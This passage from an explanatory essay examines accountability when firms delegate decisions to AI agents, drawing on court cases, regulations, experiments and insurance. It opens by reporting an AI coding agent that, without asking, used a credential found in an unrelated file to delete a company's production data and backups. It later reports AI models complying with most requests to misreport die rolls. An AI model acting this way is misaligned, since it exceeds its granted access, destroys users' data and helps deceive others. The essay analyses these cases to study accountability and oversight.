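The next day, Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential failed. Without asking, it found another in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The following morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old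 copy and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Its chief executive said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

Crane published what he called the agent's confession, a list of safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write something plausible whether or not it describes the cause. The earlier human decisions are better documented.

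| Earlier decision | Who made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| To keep a token (a digital key) with account-wide access in a project file | PocketOS | An agent on a test job could reach live data |
| To issue such tokens without making their reach obvious | Railway | Crane believed this one only managed web addresses |
| To carry out deletions sent by software at once, although people using the website had 48 hours to undo them | Railway | Nobody could cancel |
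| To rely on written instructions against destructive commands | Cursor and PocketOS | Nothing enforced the rule |
| To keep separate disaster copies elsewhere | Railway | The data came back |

The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited to particular tasks. Crane wrote that they couldn't. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that customers who took the easiest path got a broader one than they needed. Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours as well.

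Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to calling such systems "autonomous" when something fails, because the word draws attention away from the people who set the permissions, trained the model and approved its use. The PocketOS case supports their objection. The programmer who once saved the token could easily be made the crumple zone and take the blame, but the programmer's mistake became a disaster only because of choices Railway and Cursor had made.

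When an AI agent takes over a decision inside a firm, accountability shifts to the people who set the agent up. If a store manager places each order, the grocery chain can ask the manager about a bad one. If an agent places the orders, the chain needs to ask who valued an unsold loaf at €1, who capped orders at 120% of last month's volume, and who gave the agent the password to the supplier accounts. These choices affect every later order, so a careless one can do far more damage than a manager's single bad order. The people who make these choices should be senior enough to change them.

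If a grocery chain approves an AI agent to order milk, knowing that it gets 3% of orders wrong, a single wrong order may be nobody's fault. The person who approved the agent answers for the 3% error rate, and has to explain why if it reaches 8%. That is reasonable for milk, but it doesn't satisfy a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected, who wants a reason for that decision rather than an average error rate.

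### Goals that leave the cheating unsaid

Setting the goal can also be a way to avoid responsibility. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people one cent for each spot they reported across ten die rolls. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to tell a simple program what to report.

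Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. About 75% of people were honest when they had to write a rule for each die roll, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". About half were honest when they picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program. Only about 15% were honest when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A further experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar figures.

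The 15% honesty rate probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the extreme accuracy end, counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. But random choice can't explain the fall to 50% with the training examples, where it would have produced 33%, or the fall to 75% with written rules.

Other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human assistant or an AI model. About a quarter said they asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, they asked AI models to cheat no more often than they asked people, and in a similar task about declaring income for tax the difference was small. Human and AI assistants differed much more in how often they obeyed. People obeyed between about 25% and 40% of requests to cheat completely, although obeying paid them more. The AI models obeyed about 95% of these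 requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were only a few cents. The findings on how to reduce cheating carry over more easily. A general reminder about fairness did little for most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

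Whoever sets a goal for an agent should also have to write down what the agent may not do to reach it. If a manager tells a hiring system to reduce staff turnover and it rejects older applicants or people who once took medical leave, the manager can sincerely say they didn't ask for that. A written ban on such rejections would make that excuse harder to use.

Choosing an agent by its results can lead to picking a dishonest one. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who chose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, especially when the agent was a machine. A firm that compares sales agents only by revenue could also favor dishonest ones without noticing.

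### An agent on the organisation chart

Some firms give their AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 31% said their firm presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it lists AI agents on its charts. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the label matters.

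In one experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers checked budgets and the others checked job descriptions. One group read that the documents were drafted by an AI tool, another by an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the third by a human employee called Alex. All three groups reviewed the same documents.

Across all 813 managers in the final analysis, being told that drafts came from "ALEX-3" rather than from a tool made no detectable difference. But among managers whose firms already list AI agents on an org chart, those told that ALEX-3 had written the drafts caught about 16% fewer errors and were 44% more likely to ask for someone else to review them. They also held themselves less accountable and the AI more accountable. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass recounts a manager's description of a firm where people ask "Why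 did Kevin make a mistake?" about a piece of software.

This finding should carry less weight than it got in the headlines. If 23% of the final sample came from firms that put agents on their organization charts, each label reached only about 60 managers at those firms, and a result confined to a subgroup is more likely to be chance than one that holds for everybody. The firms also chose to list agents this way, so their managers may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure. But a randomly assigned label changed what those managers did with identical documents, which a survey couldn't have shown.

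A second review may make up for the missed errors. Suppose a manager who used to catch half of all errors now catches 42%. If a second reader also catches 42%, working independently, the two find 66% between them. But if the second reader assumes the first was careful and catches only 10%, they find 48%, which is less than the manager originally caught alone.

In Dunham's (2026) *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says every agent should have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This is good advice if the owner can change the agent's goal, limits and access, and can stop it. An owner without those powers is only someone the firm has chosen in advance to take the blame for mistakes they could not control.

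### When "the AI did it" reached court

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages in February 2024.

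In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). It found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Because the carelessness was the airline's own, the tribunal didn't need to decide whether software can be negligent.

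Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, points out that the Moffatt ruling is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It was also an easy case, because the chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's own site. A claimant who complained that a chatbot's forecast turned out badly would have more trouble showing that the firm was careless.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools put job applicants like him at a disadvantage. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software, which more than 11,500 organisations use. He mainly claims disparate impact, which means that a practice hurts a protected group more than others, regardless of intent.

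Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the discrimination case against it proceed, accepting that Workday could be its customers' "agent" because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. In June 2026 the judge also let the claims under California law proceed. Under that law, Workday would be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers were liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

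No court has ruled on whether Workday's hiring tools discriminate. The judge gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break it up, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that applicants can't see Workday's own tests for bias because the judge held that lawyer–client privilege covers them. Workday may therefore know whether its tools discriminate without having to disclose it.

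Some legislators have acted without waiting for the courts. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under either law, a firm can still defend itself by arguing that it took care or that something else caused the harm.

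### What firms must do before a decision goes wrong

Lawsuits come after the harm. Other rules make someone act beforehand, and several of their deadlines fall within weeks of each other.

| Rule | What someone must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection law), Article 22 | A firm may not leave a decision with legal or similarly serious effects to software alone unless a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person consents | In force since May 2018 |
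| EU AI Act, for uses such as hiring and evaluating staff | Vendors must build systems that people can understand, override and stop. Firms using them must assign trained people with the authority to do so, keep logs for at least six months and tell their workers | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must take any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and the platform must give reasons and answer requests for review within two weeks | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
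| California civil rights rules | Employers must not use software that discriminates unlawfully, and must keep its records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Firms must give notice before software replaces human judgment on jobs, loans or housing, explain its use on request, and often let people opt out | 1 January 2027 |

Most of these rules depend on whether a person was really involved, which gives firms an incentive to add one who signs everything. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Under California's privacy rules, a reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant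 information, and have the authority to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court rejected another argument for avoiding responsibility. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA said it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, neither company would owe her an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The American judge in Mobley's case reasoned similarly about a vendor that screens applicants for its customers.

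By that logic, when the grocery chain's software leaves 380 applicants off the manager's list, it has probably made 380 automated decisions, even though a person makes the appointment. The chain would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and under two of them, contract and consent, it must let rejected applicants put their case to a person who can change the result. Few applicants would probably ask, but the chain would still have to be able to explain why the software ranked someone 212th. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22, which would make it easier for firms to rely on the contract exception.

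The Platform Work Directive does most to prevent crumple zones. It requires the people who oversee a platform's systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. A reviewer who fears being blamed for every override will approve whatever the system recommends. The protection covers only platforms such as Uber, so it does not extend to the grocery chain's recruiters.

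Europe's general oversight duties are at least a year away because the AI Act was postponed. Medsker and Virmani call the postponement a retreat, and point out that the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove their case. But the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. For products sold after 9 December 2026, people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving carelessness. The directive wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because it covers only individuals and excludes data used for work.

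### What directors have to watch

Unlike these rules, company law in Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, covers whether the board was paying attention. Each director must be a natural person, so a company can't give an AI system a board seat. Owners may keep original judgment, but in a large company the directors are the ones shareholders can sue.

Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious legal and safety problems to the board, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people who had eaten contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, the company's most important risk, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' case proceed.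 A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to senior managers.

If the grocery chain were a Delaware company, its directors wouldn't have to check dairy orders, but they would have to make sure somebody tells them if the ordering agent keeps buying from a dairy under recall. The standard is low, since shareholders must show bad faith, and an inadequate system alone doesn't prove it. A board that hands food purchasing to an agent and never asks for a report on it is much closer to bad faith.

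Directors' duty of oversight mostly doesn't cover business judgment. When shareholders sued Citigroup's directors for missing the danger in subprime mortgages, a Delaware court dismissed those claims in 2009 because directors aren't liable merely for misjudging a business risk. So a board that expands into Portugal on an AI system's advice and loses €50 million hasn't breached its duty just because the advice was wrong.

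How the board reached the decision can still matter. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company in about two hours, after a 20-minute talk and without reading the agreement. A board that spends an hour on a 40-page AI memo would resemble that one, although Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones have done so. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. The statute covers reliance on officers, employees and other persons, which doesn't obviously include software.

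### What insurers will cover

A firm that has to answer for its agents will want insurance. Knight thought insurance required similar cases whose losses someone could count. Insurers have begun seeking ways to exclude AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Berkley's wording would exclude almost any claim involving AI from certain policies, including those that protect directors. Verisk, which writes standard contracts for much of the American industry, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover starting in January 2026.

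If the AI-designed seaweed lasagne made a customer ill, general liability insurance would ordinarily cover the claim. Under the new clause, the insurer could refuse to pay because generative AI wrote the recipe, even though it would have paid if a cook had made the same mistake. A firm that delegates a decision to AI may therefore lose cover it already had.

Other insurers sell cover for AI specifically. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a start-up backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for faulty AI tools in 2025. Armilla tests the system first and pays only if performance later falls well below that level, for instance if a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time drops to 85%. This is close to Knight's insurer with a record of burnt buildings, because the insurer has defined a failure, measured how often it happens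 and set a price.

Insurers also need to know whether failures are likely to happen together, which a measured error rate doesn't show. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000 to a faulty agent. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay €10 million a year, give or take about €1 million, so a premium a little above €1,000 per firm is safe. If all 10,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that one fault hits every firm, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in a bad one. Hurricanes also strike many customers at once, and insurers manage that risk using long records and reinsurance. They have no long record for AI agents, and an update to the model can make last year's figures irrelevant.

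An insurer's decision to exclude AI losses doesn't show that the odds are unknowable. Insurers may be worried about correlated losses, or may not yet know who will have to pay. Workday's insurer can't easily price the chance of a judgment when no court has settled whether a vendor is liable for its customers' hiring decisions. A firm with cover also has less reason to keep its AI agents' permissions narrow, which is a form of moral hazard. Insurers will cover some of the risks they now exclude as claims accumulate and courts decide cases. They sold cyber policies for years before they had good records of attacks.

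Underwriters insure some unique events by setting a price based on their own opinion. This price is an estimate in Knight's sense, and the underwriter makes money only if such estimates are good on average. A premium for an AI agent is still useful to a board, because it comes from someone outside the firm who loses money if the agent is worse than expected.

The grocery chain's dairy orders are probably insurable but too cheap to be worth insuring. For its shortlists, the chain needs cover against discrimination claims and should check whether its policy still provides it when software ranks the applicants. In Portugal, the chain could perhaps add cover for the accuracy of its stock system. It couldn't insure itself against a price war, whether a person or an AI system recommended the country, so the owners would bear that loss.
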